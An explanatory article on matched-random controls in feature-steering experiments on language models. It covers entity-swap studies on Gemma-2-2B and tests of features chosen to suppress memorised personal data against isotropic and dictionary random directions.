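# Matched-random controls in feature-steering experiments

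## What is a feature swap, and why compare it with random features?

Feature steering is a way of testing, and sometimes changing, what a language model does. Researchers strengthen or weaken a feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity, while the model processes a prompt, and see how its predictions change. A feature swap weakens the features that belong to one entity, say Indiana, and strengthens those that belong to another, say Minnesota. If the model then names Minnesota's capital instead of Indiana's, the features seem to carry the meanings the researchers gave them. A matched-random control repeats the operation on features chosen without regard to their meaning. Roughly like a placebo in a drug trial, it measures how much of the change comes from interfering with the model at all.

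These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

### From activations to answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream from the first layer to the last at each token position. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier components added. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this decomposition to trace how one feature drives another. "Activation" can mean any such intermediate vector or the strength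 of a single feature.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector $x$ and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

The result is one number per token, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and taking the logarithm gives log-probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}, \qquad \log p_t = \ell_t - \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

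Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. A token's log-probability depends on all the other logits through the sum in the softmax denominator, so the token can become less likely even if its own logit doesn't change.

### Features and decoder directions

The obvious units to experiment on would be the model's neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Writing $z$ for the feature activations, its two steps are

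$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_j$ of feature $j$. When the feature is active at strength $z_j$, it contributes the vector $z_j d_j$.

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model. A transcoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in its review of the field, instead learns the mapping from the input of a component, usually an MLP, to its output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends this over depth. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it so that features at layer $\ell'$ read from the residual stream there and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ of that layer and all later ones:

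$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature has a decoder direction for each layer it writes to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines open CLTs, including one for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. Their features read the residual stream after attention and write into MLP outputs. All these dictionaries are approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a diverse set of prompts.

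Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. The label describes what activates the feature, which can differ from the feature's effect on the output, so researchers have to intervene on a feature to learn what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not steer the text towards that word, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if the preceding word had been "primary".

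### The interventions as formulas

Let $h$ be the activation under study and $z_j$ the strength of feature $j$ that the researchers recorded on some prompt. Setting the feature to zero on that prompt means subtracting its contribution:

$$h' = h - z_j d_j$$

More generally, an experimenter can add $M$ times the recorded contribution:

$$h' = h + M z_j d_j$$

With $M = -1$ this is the same removal as before. With $M = 1$ it doubles the contribution, and with $M = -2$ it subtracts twice what was there, leaving a contribution of the original size that points the opposite way. A swap applies the rule to a set $S$ of source features and a set $T$ of target features together:

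$$h' = h + M_{\text{ablate}} \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i \; + \; M_{\text{amplify}} \sum_{j \in T} z_j d_j$$

A feature specific to Minnesota is normally inactive on a prompt about Indiana, so its recorded activation has to come from a prompt about Minnesota.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such swaps on Gemma-2-2B, with default multipliers of $-2$ and $20$. Asked for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, the model answered Indianapolis before the swap and began "St", for Saint Paul, after it. They describe the $-2$ as driving a feature's contribution to near zero, but under the additive formula it reverses the contribution's sign. Overshooting zero is common. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original value before the prediction changed meaningfully.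 They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, and they call their choice of scale somewhat ad hoc.

CLTs add another complication because each $d_j$ stands for several vectors at several layers. A change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change that the feature would produce at layer 3, so adding both would count that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a range of layers. Birardi and Paulo add the scaled vectors to the residual stream at the downstream layers, so when they use a multiplier of 20, the effective multiplier may be higher. Their random control has the same problem because it uses the same procedure.

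Clamping is a different operation. It fixes the strength at which the feature ends up, whatever its strength was before:

$$h' = h + (c - z_j)\, d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's current activation. Suppose the recorded activation is 2 and $M = 3$, so the additive rule adds 6. A feature currently active at 2 ends at 8, and one that is silent at another position ends at 6. Clamping to $c = 8$ gives 8 in both places. The software library *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to arbitrary values in this way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped single SAE features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Birardi and Paulo, the effect levelled off at around ten times a feature's maximum observed activation. A "10×" in a clamping study is therefore not the same dose as an $M$ of 10 in an additive one.

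Implementations also differ in what happens to the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the largest feature activation to the chosen feature, decode the whole altered code and put the result in place of the original activation, which discards that remainder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, keep it. They take a fixed group $G$ of 6 or 12 features, record the group's activations on two sentences with contrasting answers, and add only the decoded difference to the second sentence's activation:

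$$h' = h + D_G\,(z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{recipient}})_G$$

This is a swap within a single group of features, with multipliers of $-1$ and $1$.

### A small example

Suppose the vocabulary contained only three tokens: "Indianapolis", the source answer; "Saint", the target answer; and "the", which stands for every other token. The logits below are invented, and the resulting probabilities are in brackets.

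| | Indianapolis | Saint | the | Logit margin of "Saint" | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 (0.94) | 1 (0.02) | 2 (0.05) | −4 | 0 |
| Swap that redirects | 1 (0.02) | 5 (0.94) | 2 (0.05) | +3 | 3.68 |
| Swap that only suppresses | 1 (0.02) | 1 (0.02) | 5 (0.96) | −4 | 3.58 |

The logit margin of an answer is its logit minus that of its strongest competitor, and it is positive when the answer is ahead. KL divergence measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. With $p$ for the unperturbed distribution and $q$ for the perturbed one,

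$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

which is zero only when the two are identical, and which comes out in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is the average fall in log-probability, weighted by how likely each token was to begin with.

Both swaps in the table cut the probability of "Indianapolis" from 94% to 2% and move the distribution by about the same amount. A researcher who looked only at the source answer, or only at the KL divergence, could hardly tell them apart. The margin of "Saint" distinguishes them because it rises by 7 in the redirecting swap and doesn't change in the other. A swap can also suppress the source answer without changing its logit. If the logit of "Indianapolis" stays at 5 and the logit of "the" rises to 8, the probability of "Indianapolis" drops to about 5%. A researcher who recorded the logit of "Indianapolis" instead of its log-probability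 would miss this large effect.

The margin depends on which tokens count as competitors. Birardi and Paulo compare the target only with the other answers in their dataset, here the other state capitals, and take the highest value over the first ten generated positions. Under that rule, "the" doesn't count as a competitor, and the suppressing swap in the table would raise the margin from −4 to 0 even though the logit of "Saint" did not change. Zhang and colleagues compare only the two task answers, so their margin can also rise without any change in the target's logit.

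Real swaps change the model's output much more than the invented ones. For one configuration of the Indiana–Minnesota pair, Birardi and Paulo altered 282 features, amplifying 82 of them, and their linear fit to the KL divergence gives about 12.5 nats at $M = 20$. At that divergence, the probability of tokens the model had favoured typically falls by a factor of more than 200,000. Swapping labelled features can also suppress the original answer without redirecting the model to the intended one. When they swapped Kansas for New Hampshire, the Kansas features lost their influence, but the model never produced "Concord" and wrote about Oklahoma City and Tulsa instead.

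### What a random control is for

Besides the meaning of the features, an intervention on hundreds of them has a size, acts on certain layers, and pushes the activation into a region the model may rarely reach in normal use. Any of these properties could remove an answer. A random control keeps as many of them as possible without choosing features for their meaning. Birardi and Paulo write that their random sets share structural properties with the labelled ones, such as the number of features and their spread over layers, so that only the relation to the concept differs. Part of their motive was a result by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automated interpretability scores for SAE features can be similar for trained and randomly initialised transformers. A good score for a label is therefore weak evidence that the trained model uses the feature in the way the label describes.

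If features chosen without regard to meaning have the same effect as the labelled ones, the effect is no evidence for the label. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the observed change is if the label is right than if it is wrong, and the random control estimates the second probability. Suppose a labelled set removes the source answer in 95% of swaps and random sets remove it in 85%. The ratio is about 1.1, so the removal is almost no evidence that the labelled set represents Indiana.

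The label may still be correct when random features do as well as the labelled ones. The features could represent Indiana even if almost any large push would pass the test. Since a large push may be enough for one outcome but not another, the comparison has to be made separately for each. A random set may match the labelled set at removing the source answer, as Birardi and Paulo often found, but do far worse at producing the target. When the labelled set does better, the gap supports the label only to the extent that the two sets were alike in everything else.

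A run without any intervention supplies the source answer, the starting logits and the distribution $p$ in the KL divergence. Comparing a swap with this run can show that something changed but not why, because both swaps in the table differ sharply from the run without intervention.

Comparing feature steering with prompting or fine-tuning shows which method a practitioner should use, but it does not replace a random control, which tests whether the choice of features matters. Arad and colleagues make both kinds of comparison. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, their best SAE variant scored 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, while prompting the model scored 1.075. That result does not show whether selecting features by their measured effect on the output picks out anything real. To test that, they compared their selection with random subsets of the same size,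 averaged over ten draws. Selecting by effect raised the average number of concept-related tokens in a generated text from roughly 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while the random subsets produced no significant improvement.

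## What happened when random features were swapped in for labelled ones?

In June 2026, Birardi and Paulo reported 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, most of them entity swaps using either labelled or random features. At the default strength, the random sets removed the original answer in 74 to 88% of swaps, depending on the domain. In three of the four domains, they removed it more often than the labelled sets did. The random sets almost never produced the new answer.

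The first version of the work, from November 2025, contained no such interventions. A post about it, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, listed ablation and steering as planned. At that stage the evidence for the feature groups came mainly from scores that measure how much of a prompt's computation the selected features account for. Regrouping the same features hardly changed those scores, so they couldn't show whether a group deserved its label. The swaps are meant to show that. (The number of interventions is itself slightly uncertain. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, give it as 45,596, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

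### How the features got their labels

The labelled features come from attribution graphs, a technique that Ameisen and colleagues developed. An attribution graph maps the features active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributed to the predicted token. Birardi and Paulo built one for every prompt, using a public CLT dictionary with about 2.5 million features across the model's 26 layers. They kept just enough of the most influential features to account for 95% of the total influence, typically 200 to 700 per prompt.

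Next they tested what each feature responds to. A separate language model wrote four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one of the probes was "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assigned each feature a label based on its activation pattern. A feature that repeatedly peaks on "Texas" across the probes goes in the "Texas" group. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" goes in a group called "Say (Austin)", because it seems to prepare that output. The Dallas graph was unusually large, and the rules placed 458 of its 1,182 features in eight such groups.

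The prompts cover four domains, and every prompt takes two steps to answer. In the USA domain, the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city, for example by going from Fort Wayne to Indiana to Indianapolis. There is one city for each of the 50 states. In the other domains, the model must name the author of the book in which a character appears (Books, 10 characters), the founder of the company that makes a product (Products, 12 products), or the first name of the artist who made a painting (Paintings, 10 paintings). Birardi and Paulo swapped each entity with every other entity in its domain, in both directions, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs for the states.

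### One swap and its random counterpart

In the swap from Indiana to Minnesota, the source features are the groups for the city, the state and the capital in the Indiana graph, and the target features are the corresponding groups in the Minnesota graph. The source features get the default multiplier of −2 and the target features get 20. The model then writes ten tokens, and the experimenters check whether Indianapolis is absent from the output and whether Saint Paul is present.

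Birardi and Paulo let the model recompute its attention during the swap. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which makes each feature's influence easier to calculate but leaves out part of what the model does. When attention is recomputed, a change in an early layer can alter which words later layers read from, and this may undo a swap that looked promising in the graph. Birardi and Paulo therefore regard a successful swap as stronger evidence than it would be with attention frozen. Recomputing attention also gives a random perturbation more ways to disrupt the model, so their suppression rates may not carry over to experiments that freeze attention.

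Each random swap uses the same number of features from the same layers as the labelled swap. If the labelled swap uses 12 features in layer 3 and 5 in layer 20, so does the random one. The random sets exclude every feature that belongs to a concept-aligned group anywhere in the domain, so a set for Indiana and Minnesota can't contain a feature labelled "Texas" or "Say (Sacramento)", which might have produced a different state capital because of what it represents. Each pair has three random sets, drawn with fixed seeds so that others can reproduce them. That makes 7,350 random runs in the USA domain, compared with 2,450 labelled ones.

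### Suppression and hits at the default strength

The rates below are for swaps that use all three kinds of group at once, with multipliers of −2 and 20. The random rates are averages over the individual runs.

| Domain | Labelled runs | Random runs | Suppression rate, labelled | Suppression rate, random | Hit rate, labelled | Hit rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 2,450 | 7,350 | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
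| Books | 90 | 270 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 396 | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 90 | 270 | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The labelled sets suppressed the source answer more often than the random sets only in the USA domain, by about nine percentage points. In Books and Products, the random sets suppressed it more often, by more than 20 points. Birardi and Paulo call the two rates broadly similar, but this overstates the similarity in Paintings, where random features removed the painter's name about twice as often as the labelled ones. In Books, features from outside all the labelled groups suppressed the source answer in 88% of runs, compared with 64% for the labelled features. Without the control, a researcher could easily have taken the 64% rate as a sign that the labelled features carried the author's identity.

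Hit rates, however, were higher for the labelled features. In Products, 31 of the 132 labelled swaps produced the intended founder, compared with only 2 of the 396 random ones. Random sets never hit in Books or Paintings. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that disrupting the computation behind an answer is enough to remove it, while producing a particular new answer requires features that encode that answer.

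The Paintings result is weak, though. The labelled sets hit only 4 times in 90, and at least one of the Paintings hits the experimenters describe in detail is marginal. They swapped Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* for Monet's *Water Lilies*, using the groups for the painter and his first name. "Claude" had been the third-ranked answer before they intervened, and it reached a probability of only about 6% afterwards, while "Georges" still dominated the output.

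In Books, however, the default swap understates the effect of the labelled features. When Birardi and Paulo changed only the book and author groups, and not the character group, the hit rate rose from about 6% to 66.7%. In the USA domain, leaving out the city raised it from 31.5% to 43.6%. They think features for the city or the character encode what the model has just read and interfere with the new answer. The random sets in the table match the full labelled sets, so we don't know how often random sets the size of these smaller selections would have removed the source answer. I expect fewer features to do less damage, but the published rates don't show whether this is true.

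### What a miss looks like

In 63.3% of labelled swaps in the USA domain, the source answer disappeared but the target answer didn't appear. The figures for Products and Paintings are 44.3% and 36.3%. Birardi and Paulo give 66.2% for Books, which can't be right if the overall suppression rate there is 64.4%, because these swaps are a subset of the suppressed ones. For the random sets, subtracting the hit rate from the suppression rate gives at least 79% in the USA domain and at least 74% in the others.

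Two swaps missed the intended answer even though the features clearly carried information about the target entity. In a swap from Windows to Oculus that used only the company groups, the model dropped the source answer and gave a probability of about 55% to "Rift", the name of Oculus's headset. The probability of the intended answer, the first name of the founder, Palmer Luckey, stayed near zero. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not the capital. A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma failed differently, producing "AddTagHelper", a piece of computer code, as its first token.

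All three failures count equally as misses in the hit rate. If labelled misses tend to stay close to the target and random misses tend to be gibberish, the real difference between the two kinds of set is larger than the difference in hit rates. All the detailed cases Birardi and Paulo publish come from labelled swaps, so they don't establish how often misses follow this pattern.

The suppression rates have a different problem, because they may include swaps where the source answer was already missing. Birardi and Paulo note that the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska are often not the model's top prediction even without an intervention. When one of these states is the source, its capital may be absent from the output whatever the features do, and the swap would still count as a suppression. The total of 2,450 pairs shows that they included these states. They don't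 report how often the source answer was absent without an intervention, so it's unclear how much of the 83.4% the random features caused.

### Two hit rates that can't both be right

The random hit rate for the USA domain also conflicts with another figure in the same work. A rate of 4.6% over 7,350 runs means about 338 hits. Each pair had three random sets, so at least 113 pairs, or 4.6% of them, must have had a hit. Birardi and Paulo also report a best-of-three figure, for which they test each set at other strengths as well and take the best result for each pair. This figure cannot be below 4.6%, because they keep the default runs among the candidates and choose a hit over any miss. They report 0.7%, or about 17 pairs.

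The search over strengths doesn't explain the discrepancy. According to the breakdown of its results, only 5 pairs counted as hits before the search began, when there should have been at least 113. The same check finds no discrepancy for Products, where 2 hits in 396 runs correspond to 2 pairs out of 132.

The most likely cause is a difference in scoring. Birardi and Paulo define a hit in more than one way. In the main text, the continuation has to contain the first token of the target answer, while the caption to their map of state swaps requires that token to be the model's top prediction. The appendix has a looser rule, which counts a hit if the first piece of text the model writes occurs anywhere inside the target answer. Taken literally, that rule would make a garbled output beginning with "on" a hit for both Madison and Jackson. Random sets produce a lot of disrupted text, so they could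 score accidental hits this way. This explanation remains a guess, because Birardi and Paulo state that they scored every condition under the appendix's rule.

The labelled sets had a higher hit rate than the random sets, whichever figure for the random rate is correct. The conflict between the figures only prevents a precise estimate of the ratio, which is about seven if the random rate is 4.6% and far larger if the lower figure is correct.

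### What the random sets did not share

The random features were not matched to the labelled ones on total graph influence, so the labelled features could have an advantage simply because they sit at influential points in the graph. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge this in their appendix, which contradicts their statement that concept alignment is the only property that varies between the two sets. They ran a second control that matches influence.

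They didn't match the size of the perturbation either. The size of a feature's push is its recorded activation times the multiplier times the length of its decoder direction, and activations differ widely. Among their example features, one that responds to "iPhone" peaks at about 9, and one related to capitals reaches 55 on its original prompt. If their decoder directions both had length 1, a multiplier of 20 would give pushes of about 180 and 1,100. Two sets with the same number of features in the same layers can therefore disturb the model to very different degrees.

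Random sets may have suppressed more answers than labelled ones in Books, Products and Paintings because they perturbed the model more. Birardi and Paulo don't publish a comparison of perturbation norms or KL divergences between labelled and random runs, although they say their released data include KL divergences for the swaps. Without that comparison, the higher random suppression rates don't show that the labelled features matter less to the source answer than random ones do.

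The hits are harder to explain by a difference in the size of the push. Pushing too hard with a random set might have prevented a target answer that a gentler push would have produced, but lower strengths added few random hits in any domain.

Birardi and Paulo write that the random sets share the "eligibility" of the labelled ones, but they don't define the term or specify the pool they drew from or the activation values they used. Under the additive rule, a feature that is inactive on the recorded prompt has an activation of zero and adds nothing, however large the multiplier. The suppression rates make it very unlikely that they drew from all 2.5 million features and used the real activations, because nearly every random feature would then have been inactive and most random swaps would have left the model unchanged.

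They may instead have drawn from the unlabelled features in the same attribution graphs. The Dallas prompt had 724 of these. All had passed the influence threshold, so many presumably helped produce the original answer, and reversing their contributions could remove it for that reason. The "random" features would then be part of the mechanism under study, and an 83% suppression rate would be weak evidence of what an arbitrary push does.

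The other possibility is that they drew from a wider pool and assigned activations, for example by giving each random feature the value of the labelled feature it replaced. The activations in the two sets would then be closer in size. But the swap would also switch on features that the model doesn't normally use in such a context, so the suppression would look much more like generic disruption. The paper's description fits either procedure, and someone would have to check the released code to find out which was used.

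The description also doesn't specify whether the layer counts match separately for the ablated and the amplified features. With multipliers of −2 and 20, moving even a few features between the two groups would considerably change the strength of the swap.

### How far the result reaches

All the swaps use one small model, one dictionary and English prompts. The model's exact version is somewhat unclear, because Birardi and Paulo mostly write Gemma-2-2B but name Gemma-2-2B-it, the version tuned to follow instructions, in their limitations section. Neuronpedia, which hosts the dictionary, lists the dictionary under the plain model on its *Gemma-2-2B* page.

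Every task is a two-step factual question whose answer is a name. Birardi and Paulo haven't tested code, dialogue, instructions or longer chains of reasoning, where it may be much less clear what counts as the source or target answer.

The number of swaps also makes the evidence look broader than it is. State capitals account for 2,450 of the 2,762 pairs, and the other three domains contain only 32 entities in total, each used in many swaps. In Books, a single character with badly chosen features would affect 18 of the 90 pairs, 9 as the source and 9 as the target.

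## Do features chosen to suppress private data beat random directions?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested features chosen to make a model less likely to reveal personal data. They aimed only to suppress the answer, with no target answer to produce in its place. Unlike Birardi and Paulo, they matched the size of the feature and random pushes at every token. Judged by log-probability alone, 17 of their 36 cases looked successful, but only one still did after they added a second measure and a comparison with random directions.

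The method being checked comes from *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025). Language models can memorise personal data during training and repeat it in response to certain prompts. After Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma 2 model on the Enron emails, it gave the correct email address in response to 5.15% of prompts designed to extract one. Zeroing the 2,000 SAE features most active on email addresses cut this to 0.01%, while average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only from 58.52% to 58.05%. The main results compare SAE features with interventions made without an SAE, but include no random control.

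### Thirty-six cases

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical notes that end with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained an SAE at about 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth. Three models, three layers and four kinds of data give 36 cases.

For each case, they looked for features that were strongly active near the personal data, intervened on them one at a time, and kept the one that most lowered the log-probability of the correct value. They chose the feature using 10 invented patients and evaluated it on 50 others in nine prompt formats, including Korean and JSON, so each result is an average over 450 contexts.

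The intervention applies the additive rule with $M = -2$ at every token position $t$. It adds $-2 z_t d_f$ to the activation $h_t$, where $f$ is the chosen feature, so $h_t$ does not change where $f$ is inactive.

### Two kinds of random direction

The first control keeps the size of the push and replaces its direction. With $m_t = \lVert z_t d_f \rVert$ as the size of the feature's contribution at token $t$, it is

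$$h'_t = h_t + M m_t r$$

where $r$ is an isotropic random vector of length 1, meaning that every direction in the activation space is equally likely. The same $r$ serves for every token in a run, because the chosen feature also pushes in a single direction throughout. Lee and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds.

They worried that this control might be unfair. The activations a model produces in normal use probably occupy a small part of the space, and an isotropic vector is nearly orthogonal to almost every direction in that part. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/64. Adding such a vector might move the activation outside its normal region and ruin the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to personal data. The chosen feature could then do worse than random directions even if it did represent names.

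The second control therefore takes its direction from another feature $g$ in the same SAE:

$$h'_t = h_t + M m_t \frac{d_g}{\lVert d_g \rVert}$$

Lee and colleagues drew 20 such features per case. $f$ still determines the positions and size of the push, regardless of how active $g$ is. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also uses both kinds of control, with one random feature and up to 50 isotropic directions at the same strength.

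Steering along a dictionary direction may also push the activation outside the range the model normally produces. With a negative multiplier, the control subtracts a feature that may be inactive at that token, which the model would not normally do.

### The selectivity ratio and the four criteria

The first measure, $\Delta_{\mathrm{lp}}$, is the change in the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct value. The second uses their ranks. If $\mathrm{rank}_t$ is a token's position in the model's list of candidates, then

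$$b_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_t \log_2 \mathrm{rank}_t$$

and $\Delta_{\mathrm{br}}$ is the change in this sum. A token in first place contributes zero. The rank matters because a token can lose probability and still be the model's first choice, in which case the model would go on revealing it.

For each measure, the selectivity ratio compares the effect of the chosen feature with that of the isotropic control:

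$$\mathrm{Sel}_{\mathrm{lp}} = \frac{|\Delta_{\mathrm{lp}}^{\text{chosen}}|}{|\Delta_{\mathrm{lp}}^{\text{random}}|}, \qquad \mathrm{Sel}_{\mathrm{br}} = \frac{|\Delta_{\mathrm{br}}^{\text{chosen}}|}{|\Delta_{\mathrm{br}}^{\text{random}}|}$$

To pass, a case needs $\Delta_{\mathrm{lp}} \le -0.3$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{br}} \ge 1$ and a ratio of at least 5 on both measures. The two thresholds on effect size are modest. A fall of 0.3 in log-probability cuts a token's probability by about a quarter, and the rank sum rises by 1 if a single token drops from first place to second.

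The phone-number case in layer 8 of Llama comes close to passing. The chosen feature lowers the log-probability by 1.951 and the random directions lower it by 0.174, a ratio of 11.2. But the chosen feature raises the rank sum by 14.42 and the random directions raise it by 4.22, a ratio of only 3.4, so the case fails.

### One case out of 36

Of the 17 cases that pass on log-probability, 14 also pass the rank threshold, but 13 of those 14 then fail the comparison with random directions. In 8 of the 17 cases, the isotropic directions lowered the log-probability more than the chosen feature did.

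The chosen feature fell short of random directions most clearly at layer 20 of Gemma. For names, it lowered the average log-probability by 2.8, which divides a token's probability by about 17 and would look like a strong result without a control. Random directions of the same size lowered it by 7.5, so the feature's effect was 0.37 times as large (2.805 / 7.524). The random directions had the larger effect for all 50 patients.

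Lee and colleagues ran the second control on four cases, all involving names. The figures below are changes in log-probability.

| Case | Chosen feature | Isotropic directions (mean) | Dictionary directions (mean ± standard deviation) | Dictionary directions that suppressed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 ± 6.38 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 ± 3.48 | 14 of 20 |
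| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 ± 0.30 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 ± 0.014 | 0 of 20 |

In Gemma, all 20 dictionary directions beat the chosen feature, so the isotropic result was not an artefact of unfamiliar directions. In layer 8 of Llama, the two controls led to opposite conclusions. The chosen feature had more than twice the effect of the isotropic directions, but 14 of the 20 dictionary directions beat it. A researcher using only isotropic directions would have concluded that the feature was somewhat special.

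In all four cases, isotropic directions were less disruptive on average than dictionary directions, the opposite of the concern that the second control was meant to address. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) had already reported that adding randomly selected SAE features that were inactive in the context changed GPT-2's next-token distribution more than adding isotropic directions of equal length. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) similarly reported that in Gemma-2-9B, directions for concepts such as wealth and gender disturbed a late layer more than isotropic noise did. Isotropic noise is therefore probably the easier control to beat, and the 32 cases that Lee and colleagues tested only against it might look worse against dictionary directions.

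### The feature that passed

Only names in layer 16 of Llama meet all four criteria. The chosen feature lowers the log-probability in every prompt format, by between 0.62 and 1.35, while random directions of the same size do almost nothing. The ratio of 1,995 that Lee and colleagues report shouldn't be taken literally, because its denominator is close to the smallest effect they can measure. Against the average dictionary direction, the ratio would be about 150, which is still very large.

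The intervention left Llama's other abilities largely intact but impaired Gemma's and Qwen's. Lee and colleagues tested three of the cases on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, two medical and one general. Llama's scores changed by no more than one percentage point. Gemma's fell by 14 to 26 points with the layer-20 feature, and Qwen's fell by 12 to 33.5 points with the layer-18 feature. On the four-option medical exam, Qwen dropped from 57% to 23.5%, about what guessing would give.

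Even without a random control, these losses are evidence that the Gemma and Qwen features don't represent only patients' names. The intervention changes nothing where a feature is inactive, so both features must be active on ordinary exam questions, where a feature for names alone should be inactive.

### How much depends on the choices Lee and colleagues made

**Thresholds.** When Lee and colleagues required a ratio of 2 on both measures, three cases passed. At 10, the same single case passed as at 5. They didn't run a looser test in which the chosen feature only has to beat the isotropic directions on both measures by any amount, but their published figures show that 6 of the 14 cases with large enough effects would pass it. The pass rate of one in 36 therefore reflects a demanding standard, though 8 of the 14 fail even the loosest test.

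The ratio has a flaw of its own, because it ignores signs. For email addresses in layer 18 of Qwen, the chosen feature lowered the log-probability by 0.442 and the random directions raised it by 0.297. These are opposite effects, but the ratio is 1.49, which makes them look alike. (The case also fails the rank threshold, so the total isn't affected.)

The 36 cases are also less independent than they look. In three of the nine layers, the same feature was selected for all four kinds of data. The list of selected features has only 21 different features across the 36 cases, and 8 of them account for all 17 apparent successes.

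The same multiplier can produce pushes of different strengths in different models. Random pushes of the matched size lowered the log-probability of names by 7.5 in layer 20 of Gemma and by 0.001 in layer 16 of Llama, so the Gemma push was presumably much stronger. The one success comes from a case where the push was weak enough that a random direction had essentially no effect.

Lee and colleagues varied the multiplier from −1 to −5 in three cases, using two of the nine prompt formats. They report that the Llama feature beat random directions at every strength, while the Gemma feature always did worse. The Qwen feature beat random directions at −1 and −2 but did worse from −3 onwards, so the strength can decide the outcome in borderline cases. They tried nothing weaker than −1, so some of the features that lost might have beaten random directions with weaker steering.

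Lee and colleagues trained one SAE per layer, with the same settings, on 50,000 synthetic notes assembled from stock sentences. The SAEs reconstruct the notes well overall, but at the tokens containing personal data, the error is 39% of the activation's length in the deepest layer tested in Llama and 36% in the deepest tested in Qwen. None of the eight cases in those two layers passes even the log-probability threshold. These failures may reflect poor SAEs more than how the models handle personal data.

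Retraining an SAE could also change which features are available. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on astronomical images, changing only the SAE's random seed shifted the main measure of control by up to 18.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues don't report a comparison across seeds.

**Selection on the evaluated metric.** Lee and colleagues call their design partly circular because they use log-probability both to choose the features and to judge them. They chose and judged on different patients, so I think ordinary overfitting matters less than the size of the push. They tested each candidate at its own activation strength, so a feature could be selected because its push was large, whatever its direction. The controls push in other directions by the same amount, which removes that advantage. This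 would explain how a feature selected for suppression could do worse than all 20 random directions. It might also be why the same feature was selected for all four kinds of data.

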